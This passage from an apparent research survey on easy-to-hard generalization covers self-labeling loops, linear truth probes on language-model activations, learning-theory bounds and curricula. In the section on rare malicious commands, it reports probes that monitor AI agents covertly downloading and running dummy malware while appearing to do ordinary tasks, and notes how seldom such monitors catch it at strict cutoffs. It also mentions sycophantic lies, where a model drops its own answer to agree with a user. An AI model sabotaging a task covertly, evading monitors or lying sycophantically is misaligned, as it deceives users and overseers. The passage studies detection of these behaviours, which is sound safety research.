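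When Lee and colleagues trained models on ordinary addition, performance collapsed after a few rounds. Models working beyond their training range tend to drop digits or steps, so the researchers began discarding suspiciously short answers. With this filter, a model that started with correct labels for up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

Multiplication was harder and worked only when the model wrote out intermediate steps. Without filtering, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems was only 13.7%. Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On five-digit by six-digit problems, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers kept were right. Combining the vote with the length filter gave near-perfect accuracy on problems up to nine digits by nine digits.

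In the remaining 6.7% of those voted answers, at least four models made the same mistake. The models differed only in their random seeds and training samples, so they could easily share a systematic mistake.

Mistakes that get through become training labels for the next round, which can produce what Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds. If each round permanently lost just 1% of the model's accuracy, the formula above leaves 43% at the end, so the reverse-addition model must have lost far less per round. Accuracy on problems the model had mislabeled fell further as training continued, because it was learning its own mistakes. It could still generalize to longer problems if those mistakes were rare enough. When Lee and colleagues deliberately inserted errors, dropped digits and near misses did more harm than random answers. Models also tolerated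 more errors after 20 rounds than after 5.

A faster schedule, which added several lengths per round, reached ten-digit by ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. It chose the next lengths using the model's true accuracy on them, and measuring that accuracy requires correct answers, which the loop is supposed to work without.

### Questions without a fixed procedure

Solving a large maze requires no facts beyond those needed for a small one, so training on small mazes can teach a model everything it needs. Many hard questions are different. The four-stars problem requires knowledge of relativity, and a model that didn't learn relativity in pretraining won't learn it by running longer. A question about the best policy may have no procedure that reliably leads to an answer, in which case extra computation can produce a more elaborate wrong answer.

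The self-labeling loop also needs problems that are only slightly harder than the last set. Digit counts provide this for addition, but Lee and colleagues call defining difficulty an open question for mathematics and natural language. A badly chosen step can ask the model for answers far beyond its ability, and the errors then enter the training data. (A later section covers a related approach that passes labels through a series of increasingly capable models.)

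Filtering out wrong answers is the other obstacle. On the mazes, a program that checked whether each move was legal worked about as well as voting, so the loop could extend to other problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Policy advice has no such checker, and models trained on similar text may agree on a wrong answer. Length isn't a useful filter either, since a good answer to a harder question isn't necessarily longer.

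Overthinking is also a concern for language models that write long reasoning, even on problems with no fixed procedure, because they too build on their own earlier output. A recurrent network can safely keep running once it reaches a fixed point, but a long argument may settle on a wrong conclusion or never settle on one.

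## Probing a model's internal states for truth

A model can make many mistakes in a long written argument, so some researchers try to read whether a claim is true directly from the model's activations. They hypothesize that a language model represents whether a statement is true, and that this representation lies along the same direction in its activations for simple and difficult statements. If they are right, a linear probe trained on statements that anyone can check would find that direction and would also separate true claims from false ones where nobody can supply labels. The easy labels would only have to locate something the model already represents, which is the simplest form of the elicitation explanation.

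### Building a truth probe

Canavan and colleagues, whose tests of easy-to-hard methods came up earlier, built their probes in a common way:

1. Put each claim in a prompt that ends where a verdict belongs, such as "I think this claim is". Make two copies, one completed with "True" and one with "False".
2. Run the model on both copies and record the activations of one layer at the last token, φ⁺ for the "True" copy and φ⁻ for the "False" copy.
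3. Center the activations by subtracting the training-set average of each group, μ⁺ or μ⁻.
4. Fit weights *w* on claims with known labels.
5. Score a new claim by the difference between its two centered activations along *w*:

$$s = w^\top\left[(\phi^+-\mu^+)-(\phi^--\mu^-)\right]$$

A logistic fit converts the score *s* into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). It makes *p* high for true claims and low for false ones by choosing the weights that minimize the average of −log *p* over the true claims and −log(1 − *p*) over the false ones.

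Without centering, the difference between the words "True" and "False" would outweigh everything else. As an invented example, suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, one for the last word and one for whether the completed claim is right. The averages are (5, 1) for the "True" copies and (1, 1) for the "False" copies. A true claim gives (5.1, 1.6) for its "True" copy and (0.9, 0.5) for its "False" copy. These differ by (4.2, 1.1), so most of the difference comes from the last word. Centering subtracts the averages, which leaves a difference of (0.2, 1.1). With weights of (0, 2), the score is 2.2 and *p* is 0.90.

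The choice of layer can also depend on labels for hard problems. Canavan and colleagues picked the layer where an unsupervised method did best on ordinary GSM8K problems, which required knowing the answers.

Studies of truth probes usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks statements backward. Computing the AUROC requires no cutoff between "true" and "false", but anyone using the probe to label statements has to choose one, and a cutoff that works on easy statements may not work on hard ones.

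### Evidence for a shared direction

Much of this work goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Marks and Tegmark wrote simple, uncontroversial statements and recorded how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represented them. One set compares numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and another translates Spanish words. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, even though the two sets have almost nothing in common except that some of the statements in each are true.

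A probe might detect how probable a piece of text is instead of whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements, where probable text can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the statement false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at separating true from false statements on some datasets of this kind.

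Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the model uses the direction. They added it to the activations for false Spanish translations and subtracted it for true ones, then asked the model whether each translation was true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model gives the wrong label as confidently as it normally gives that label when it is correct. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a direction taken from number comparisons scored 0.66 for making the model label false translations true and 1.03 for making it label true ones false.

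The shared direction appeared only in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true "larger than" and "smaller than" statements lay in opposite directions, as if the model mainly represented which number was bigger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they lay in the same direction. Training on both kinds of comparison improved transfer to other subjects.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a model's internal states would contain a direction that separates true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then tracking the truth of the text so far helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer model trained on data like this memorized individual facts quickly and learned to separate true from false much later.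 This mechanism gives less reason to expect the direction to be reliable for claims that no text in the pretraining data settles.

The most direct evidence on harder questions comes from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for simple statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical symbols. The probes transferred to MMLU exam questions and TriviaQA trivia questions, and on MMLU they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. That comparison may overstate the advantage of training on easy examples, because the MMLU probes had roughly 4,000 training examples for activations of 4,096 numbers and could easily have overfitted.

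Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter answers. The probe accepted 80% of the model's sampled trivia answers, which raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. These figures imply that the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones.

Two further results suggest that the direction is a feature of the trained model, and that weak models may lack it. On one topic, probes scored 1.0 on the trained network but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and worked on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, the study set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

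Both studies acknowledge that a "truth" direction might really track what people commonly believe. On simple facts, the true answer is also the popular answer, so easy labels can't separate the two. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that researchers can only establish what a probe measures with test cases in which the possible targets disagree. (A later section covers probes on models trained to repeat a person's mistakes.)

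### Where transfer weakens

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) made statements harder in small steps while keeping the subject the same, working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" still worked on statements that contained "not" or joined two facts with "and". It did much worse on statements that required counting, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

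Somewhat harder training data didn't fix this. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model did represent whether the longer statements were true, but the probe trained on shorter ones didn't detect it. On arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

Some of these failures may have causes other than the direction. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on such equations, so the model may not have worked out the answer by the last token. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could solve the problems when asked, and their harder statements were also longer. Their largest model had about 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

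A probe can also score well on its own test set and still measure something other than truth. In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on plain city statements almost always ranked true statements above false ones when tested on other plain statements, but did the reverse on negated ones. It was probably detecting something like whether the city and the country are associated.

Generalization also depends on differences other than difficulty. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to a science question and agrees with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of data,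 including these lies, did well on every kind.

Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some truth directions that are general and others specific to a subject, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of both. This makes varied easy data better than a large amount of one kind, though developers can only include subjects that people can label. They could predict transfer between two datasets almost perfectly from the angle between their probes, after weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. This requires a probe trained on the target data, so a developer can't use this method to find out in advance whether easy labels will work on unlabeled hard problems.

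The general direction may also work better for detecting truth than for steering a model toward it. In an 8-billion-parameter model, pushing activations along most of the subject-specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing along the general direction slightly weakened it. Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, also seems to weaken transfer. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version.

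### Model size and the number of labels

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how probe quality changes with model size. They built pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as which branch of the military a person served in, and trained probes with between 32 and a million labels. They define error as 1 minus AUROC. With a million labels, the error on truth judgments fell from 0.18 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. The trend for a model with *N* billion parameters is

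$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

so each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14%, and halving the error takes a model about 23 times larger. The rate varies among model families, from 7% per doubling for Ministral-3 to 24% for Qwen3.5.

With *D* labels, the error is approximately

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where *B* is about 3,400 for Qwen2.5. The error starts at 0.5, which is chance, and falls toward E(*N*) as labels accumulate. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 for a 7-billion model and 0.18 for a 72-billion one. The formula is only a rough guide, since it typically misses by about 0.03.

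Truth is therefore easier to read from larger models, and probing them takes fewer labels, which is encouraging for any method that relies on probes. But Wu and Wei trained and tested on the same kind of short factual statement, so their laws don't show how much error remains when a probe trained on easy problems is applied to hard ones. For easy-to-hard training, that error matters more than the number of labels needed, because developers can usually afford plenty of easy labels.

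### Stress tests with distracting features

Canavan and colleagues trained their easy-to-hard probe only on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements and compared it with several unsupervised methods. (Adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets made little difference in preliminary tests.) One of the unsupervised methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), comes from a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues. It looks for a direction that gives the "True" and "False" copies opposite and confident probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, by minimizing

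$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The left term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the right term is small when one of them is close to zero. Another method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences between the copies vary most. Neither method uses labels to indicate that the direction should be about truth.

To test the effect of distracting features, Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a GSM8K problem with two solutions, one right and one wrong, and the claim that the first was more correct. They then added a feature that favored one solution at random.

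| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor gave the same answer as one solution | Most methods lost more than 10 points |
| One solution had odd punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| One solution was in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |

A method that always followed the professor would be right half the time. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's endorsement was the most harmful of the three features because it is the most salient, meaning that the model represents it most strongly. The next section covers why methods tend to pick up the strongest feature. Alternatively, the endorsement may have changed the model's own estimate of the right answer, since professors are usually right. A probe could then detect the model's belief accurately and still be wrong about the mathematics.

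The results were worse on real political claims from a fact-checking website. Each claim had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a claim was politically left-wing, every method tracked political leaning. When it asked whether the claim was factually correct, nearly every method still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones. This included the probe trained on number comparisons, which contain no politics, so its political lean must have come from the model's activations.

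A similar problem appeared with comments from a news site. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The exception relied on prompting.

### Rare malicious commands

Easy-to-hard training has one clear advantage over unsupervised methods, which learn from unlabeled examples of the hard task. In security work, nearly all of those examples may be harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance on sequences of ten computer commands written by AI agents, using training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a dummy malware file while appearing to do an ordinary task.

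The easy-trained probe doesn't use these training sets, so their balance couldn't affect it. It scored an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75 on the sets with 99% or 100% safe sequences. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the easy-trained probe scored only 0.67, and CCS reached 0.75 when half of its training examples were malicious. Being unaffected by imbalance is therefore only useful if the probe generalizes from the easy data, which here seems to have depended on model size.

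A detector with an AUROC of 0.87 could still miss most malicious sequences if it had to avoid flagging safe ones. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a cutoff that flagged 1% of the safe sequences would catch about 23% of the malicious ones. At an AUROC of 0.67, it would catch about 4%.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length. A weaker model had also written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have earned part of its score by recognizing the weaker model's style.

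A developer with a few confirmed malicious examples can also train a probe on them alongside many negative examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of each. The gain shrank to 0.012 when spam probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, so this method also helps less when the data changes.

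### Questions without answers

Some hard questions have no correct answer, and a good probe would give them intermediate scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership, and scored them with Llama 3.1 70B. They measured relative confidence as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from the mathematics:

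$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)+\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P)+\frac{1}{4}(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

*G* and *P* are the scores on mathematics and politics, with means μ. If both sets of scores have the same mean and variance, relative confidence is 50%. If the political scores instead have a quarter of the variance of the mathematics scores, it is 80%.

Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. A prompting method that repeatedly relabeled its own examples eventually marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics. The number-comparison probe was unlikely to handle these questions well, because every statement in its training data was either true or false.

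A probe trained with labels for this task did much better when the researchers set its target for political opinions to 0.5. A developer could add unanswerable questions to the easy data in the same way, but would have to know which questions are unanswerable, and people often don't know this for hard problems.

### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the probes more robust. The first adds the CCS objective on unlabeled hard problems to the supervised objective on number comparisons. They hoped the hard problems would reveal which features matter there and the labels on the easy comparisons would rule out irrelevant ones.

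The other way is to combine many directions, either random ones or the leading principal components, into an ensemble. One version adds directions one at a time, reversing any that disagree with the ensemble so far on at least half of the examples. If most of the directions reflect the professor's endorsement, the ensemble will too. A second version weights each direction based on how well it does on number comparisons. Under the paper's formula, a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy set gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5.

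These methods sometimes beat the simpler ones but were not reliable. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that tracked factual correctness more than political leaning on the political claims, but they did no better than the others at avoiding toxicity on the news comments. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, weighting the components by number comparisons gave a mediocre AUROC on the mathematics. Rescaling the directions to have equal influence worsened performance on the problems with the professor.

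Canavan and colleagues didn't test supervised fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so their results don't show how well easy-to-hard training works when it changes the model itself. Every method they tested gave its verdict without written reasoning, which probably matters most on the word problems. They acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with political opinions is unrealistic, and that they didn't consider models that deliberately interfere with a probe. They suggest handling imbalanced data by labeling it roughly with a weak classifier and then rebalancing it, though this is untried. In real use, there might be no sign that a probe is following the wrong feature, a problem discussed in a later section.

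## When theory predicts success or failure

A probe trained on number comparisons can score perfectly on them while tracking something other than truth. Learning theory has some general results about when a rule that works on one kind of data will also work on another.

### A limit on the error on hard problems

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers trained on labeled data from one source and used on another, such as a spam filter trained on many people's email and then given to a new user. For easy-to-hard training, the labeled source is the easy problems and the new one is the hard problems. Suppose training picks a yes-or-no rule *h* from a fixed class, such as all linear probes on one layer. Apart from sampling error, its error rate ε on hard problems satisfies

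$$\varepsilon_{\text{hard}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{easy}}(h) + D + \lambda$$

The term ε_easy(*h*) is the rule's error rate on easy problems. *D* measures how differently the two sets look to the class of rules:

$$D = \max_{h,h'}\left|P_{\text{easy}}[h \ne h'] - P_{\text{hard}}[h \ne h']\right|$$

If two rules agree on every easy problem but disagree on half of the hard ones, easy labels can't show which rule is right, and *D* is at least 0.5. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_easy + ε_hard, that any single rule in the class achieves.

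To prove the bound, let *h\** be the rule that achieves λ. On easy problems, *h* and *h\** can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates on those problems. On hard problems, that rate can be higher by at most *D*. Adding *h\**'s error on hard problems gives the bound.

Estimating *D* requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and used its accuracy to measure the distance between them, although this can underestimate *D*. If a classifier in the class separates easy from hard problems perfectly, *D* is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Easy and hard problems are often simple to tell apart, as Lugoloobi and colleagues found when they predicted difficulty from word frequencies.

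Estimating λ does require labels for hard problems. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labels to estimate it accurately wouldn't need to adapt a classifier from another source. Suppose every rule in the class ignores relativity. Some may answer every high-school physics question correctly, but they all fail on questions about fast-moving observers, so λ is large. If the class also includes rules that use relativity, λ can be small, but *D* is large because the two kinds of rule agree at low speeds and disagree at high ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that bringing the two sets closer may not help if no rule does well on both.

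In experiments on Amazon reviews, Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as small enough to ignore. Reviews of different products use very different words, but a single classifier that weighted every positive and negative word correctly would probably work for all of them. For classifiers tested on clothing reviews, training on more distant kinds of product gave higher error. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was above one half, so the error bound was no better than flipping a coin. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing candidate training sets than for predicting accuracy.

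The theory also covers training on a mix of source and target labels. With the 1,600 word features used and an estimated distance of 0.715, it implies that the source data should be ignored entirely, however much there is, once about 3,130 target labels are available.

### An example with two features

Suppose a model represents each claim with two numbers. *T* is +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. *S* is +3 or −3, depending on something irrelevant to the claim's truth, such as whether it sounds confident. On easy problems, *S* and *T* always have the same sign.

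A linear probe computes *aT* + *bS* and is trained to output +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones. Any weights with *a* + 3*b* = 1 fit every easy problem exactly, including (1, 0), which uses only truth, and (0, 1/3), which uses only confidence. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, (0.1, 0.3). This fit relies mostly on *S* because a weight on *S* affects the output three times as much as an equal weight on *T*. This is why salience matters so much in experiments such as the one with the professor's endorsement.

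Now suppose *S* is independent of *T* on hard problems.

| *T* | *S* | Output with (0.1, 0.3) | Output with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | 1.0 | 1 |
| +1 | −3 | −0.8 (wrong) | 1 |
| −1 | +3 | 0.8 (wrong) | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −1.0 | −1 |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The bound gives exactly this limit, since the easy error and λ are 0 and *D* is 0.5.

Adding more easy examples of the same kind, even a million, doesn't change the weights. Adding easy examples in which *S* and *T* disagree also requires *a* − 3*b* = 1. The only exact fit is then (1, 0), which gets every hard problem right. If these examples make up 10% of the easy data, the bound on hard error falls only to 40%, although the true error is zero, so the bound limits the error but doesn't predict it.

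The number of such examples matters if training allows some error in exchange for smaller weights. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights, making 1% of the examples disagree gives weights of about (0.33, 0.22), and the probe still follows *S*. With 10%, the weights are about (0.79, 0.06), and the probe follows *T*. In reward models, Clymer and colleagues found that a handful of contrary examples usually corrected a shortcut, but 10% failed to remove the preference for shorter responses.

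Easy data should therefore include examples where truth and its likely substitutes would give different labels, such as confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones. To find substitutes that nobody has thought of, a developer can train several models that all fit the easy labels and look at the unlabeled hard problems where they disagree. Some substitutes can't be separated from truth this way, including what the labelers believe, which the next section covers.

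### Learning to combine steps

Even well-chosen easy data won't help if the model never learns the procedure that hard problems require. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a chain of lookups. Each problem gives a starting item and *k* lookup tables, each of which matches *N* items one-to-one with *N* items. The model must learn another *k* hidden tables, which stay the same across problems. The answer is the item reached by alternating between hidden and given tables. In the paper's everyday example, the model is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is asked what day he plays. It has to supply the fact that quarterbacks play football.

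A transformer with log₂ *k* + 1 layers can solve the task. But if all the training problems have the full *k* steps, the computing time or the number of examples must grow exponentially with *k*. The proof covers learners that use only approximate averages over the data, a common stand-in for gradient descent. About *Nk* examples contain enough information in principle, but the item reached partway through the chain is uncorrelated with the final answer, so a model that has learned half of the procedure gets no signal that it has made progress.

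Adding shorter chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to *k* steps to the training data means that the number of examples needed no longer grows exponentially with *k*. About *k*⁴*N*⁶ are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first layer learns the hidden tables from one-step problems, and each later layer joins two stretches computed by the layer before it. The chains can come in order of length or all mixed together, because a layer gets no useful signal until the previous one has learned its part. In a small experiment, a standard transformer learned the four-step task from 100,000 mixed problems of one, two and four steps, but failed when trained only on four-step problems.

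Both successful methods use correct answers to the longest chains, so the theorem shows that easy examples can be necessary but not that they are sufficient. In the version of the task used for training, one-step problems reveal all the hidden tables, so they contain every fact the model needs, but they don't train its later layers to combine those facts. Similarly, in OMEGA, a model trained on two skills separately almost always failed to combine them.

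### Curricula for parity

Parity functions provide another proof that easy examples can help. In this version, the input is *d* numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of *k* of them. The learner doesn't know which *k* positions matter. In a typical random input, half the numbers are −1, and no single position is correlated with the label if *k* is at least 2. An input with few −1s is easier to learn from. If the numbers have an average of μ, the average product of a position and the label is

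$$\mu^{k-1} \text{ for relevant positions}, \qquad \mu^{k+1} \text{ for the others}$$

With 10% of the numbers equal to −1, μ is 0.8. For *k* = 6, the correlations are 0.33 and 0.21, so a network can begin to identify the relevant positions one at a time.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, compared training on easy inputs first with unordered training on the same mixture of easy and typical inputs. If easy inputs make up less than 1/*d*⁴ of the data, where *d* is the number of positions in each input, training on them first takes on the order of *d* steps, while unordered training takes at least on the order of *d*². With 100 positions, that is about 100 steps against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, but the result requires that fewer than one input in 100 million be easy. The lower limit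 for unordered training applies to gradient descent with added noise. Their experiments found a similar advantage in less extreme settings. Earlier proofs needed more artificial conditions, such as labels that leak information or a very large learning rate, according to *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025).

These results fit Mordig and colleagues' finding that random order usually worked as well as easy-to-hard order. Their random mixture contained plenty of easy examples, but in the parity proof ordering helps because easy examples are too rare to influence unordered training. An ordering can also come from a teacher model. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024), a student learned parity from fewer examples when it trained on a teacher's outputs from successive stages of the teacher's training.

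Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyzed a method closer to current practice. A language model attempts each question, a checker keeps the correct solutions, and the model trains on them. The checker has to know the right answer at every level of difficulty. With 10,000 questions, a model that succeeds 1% of the time keeps about 100 solutions, and one that succeeds half the time keeps about 5,000. Better models therefore get more training data, which improves them further, and starting with easy questions can set off this cycle. The theory predicts that a curriculum helps when the gaps between difficulty levels are moderate, provided that the starting model is good enough and there are enough questions. This prediction compares guaranteed performance, so a schedule with the better guarantee might still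 do worse in practice. Liu and colleagues found gains consistent with their predictions on mathematics benchmarks.

### Procedures that fit a transformer

When hard problems are longer versions of easy ones, a model can succeed without any hard labels if it learns a procedure that works at every length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict when this happens. They used RASP, a programming language whose operations match what transformer layers can compute. In their restricted version, RASP-L, each line corresponds to at most one layer. Programs can't use loops or do arithmetic on input positions, though they can compare them.

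They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance on short inputs will probably handle longer ones under these conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can express the solution.
- The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer inputs.

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to test this. A model trained to count from one number to another, in sequences of up to 50 numbers, was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the model didn't generalize at all. On parity and ordinary addition, which have no simple RASP-L program, models did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

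Rewriting a task can make it fit. To add two long numbers, a model must match up their digits, which requires arithmetic on positions. Zhou and colleagues marked each digit with a letter and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7" and the answer became "b1 a9". Most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry had to pass through every digit. With the answer in the usual order, models failed on long carries until the training data included carries of every length. Random sums rarely contain long carries, so a program that checks only a few digits ahead fits nearly all of them, just as *S* fits the easy data in the two-feature example.

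*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner, using a related language called C-RASP. The theorem doesn't give the length of training examples needed, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no method can compute such a length for C-RASP programs in general. For a restricted set of programs, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that the necessary length can be exponential in the size of the program. For example, a program that accepts only the string of 1,000 *a*'s can store that number in about ten binary digits, but distinguishing it from a program that rejects everything takes an example 1,000 letters long.

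Parity on inputs with at most 50 *a*'s is an apparent counterexample, because C-RASP can express it but transformers trained on it fail on longer inputs. Zetzsche and colleagues explain that the program has to list every even number up to the limit, so it grows with the limit, and the number of examples that guarantees success grows exponentially. Checking for more than 50 *a*'s takes a much shorter program, and transformers learn to do it well. Their explanation is plausible but not proved, because it relies on an upper bound on the number of examples needed.

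*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that training may not easily find a short program even when one exists, because a large transformer with random starting weights tends to mix many computations together. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, assume that training finds a solution with small weights that is insensitive to small changes in them. Their bound for parity grows exponentially with input length if the model answers at once, but linearly if it writes out its steps. The bounds are loose. For a function built from ten two-bit parities on 20-bit inputs, a version that relies partly on measurements becomes informative at 8,192 examples. The fully proved version needs about 2 billion, though only about a million different 20-bit inputs exist.

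Problem format matters for language models too. In the graph experiments described earlier, training on small problems helped with larger ones in the same format, but *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* reports almost no transfer, and sometimes harm, when the same procedure appeared in a different format.

### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

In weak-to-strong training, the strong model can learn to classify examples that its weak teacher can't. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, attribute this to training examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. Suppose the task is to identify negative reviews, and the weak model recognizes only words such as "awful". It can correctly label "Awful. It lasted a week." A strong model trained on this example can also learn that lasting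 only a week is a complaint. It can then classify "It lasted a week", which the weak model can only guess at.

Under this account, the number of overlapping examples determines how well the strong model learns the hard pattern. Adding reviews that contain only the easy pattern doesn't help, and labels on reviews with only the hard pattern are mostly noise. In a simulation with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples, adding overlapping examples mainly improved accuracy on the hard-only ones.

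Shin and colleagues also used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to label data for probes on an 8-billion-parameter model, across 19 datasets. Accuracy generally rose with the share of overlapping examples. The strong model could do worse than its teacher when few examples overlapped, and it approached the accuracy of a model trained on correct labels when many did. Because nobody knows which real examples overlap, the researchers treated the examples on which the weak model was least confident as hard-only, and counted others as overlapping if their internal representations resembled the hard-only ones. Sorting mistakes could hide or exaggerate the effect.

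This account is consistent with the two-feature example, where agreement between the features misled the probe. The two cases differ in what happens to the strong feature on hard problems. The weights (0.1, 0.3) give the right answer whenever *S* is 0, because the small weight on truth then decides the result, but they fail when *S* is present and misleading. Similarly, the stronger model might handle "It lasted a week" but misread "Great, it lasted a week."

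The most useful easy problems for easy-to-hard training may be those that people can label with a simple method but that also contain the pattern needed to solve hard problems. For example, a person who multiplies two known primes already knows the factors of the result, but a model given only the result needs the full factoring procedure to find them.

### Conditions the results share

All these results require a rule that the model can represent and that is right on both easy and hard problems. The training data also has to distinguish that rule from others that work only on easy problems, or at least make it easier to learn. For problems with many steps, the model needs a useful signal before it has learned the whole procedure, which short chains and inputs with few −1s provide. A developer can check how varied the easy data is and whether a model learns the intermediate steps, but needs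 hard labels to confirm that the same rule holds on the hard problems.

None of the theories describes a large language model closely.

| Result | Correct hard labels used in training? | Main difference from a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bound by Ben-David and colleagues | No | Ignores which of several equally good rules training finds |
| Lookup chains by Wang and colleagues | Yes | Simplified transformer with some parameters fixed, trained in a few large steps |
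| Parity curriculum by Abbe and colleagues | Yes | Two-layer network, trained one layer at a time |
| Curriculum theory by Liu and colleagues | Yes, through a checker | Assumes a finite set of possible models and a stable order of difficulty |
| Short programs by Zhou and colleagues | No | Small models trained from scratch on symbol tasks |
| Overlap account by Shin and colleagues | No, weak labels | Assumes the weak model can't use hard patterns at all |

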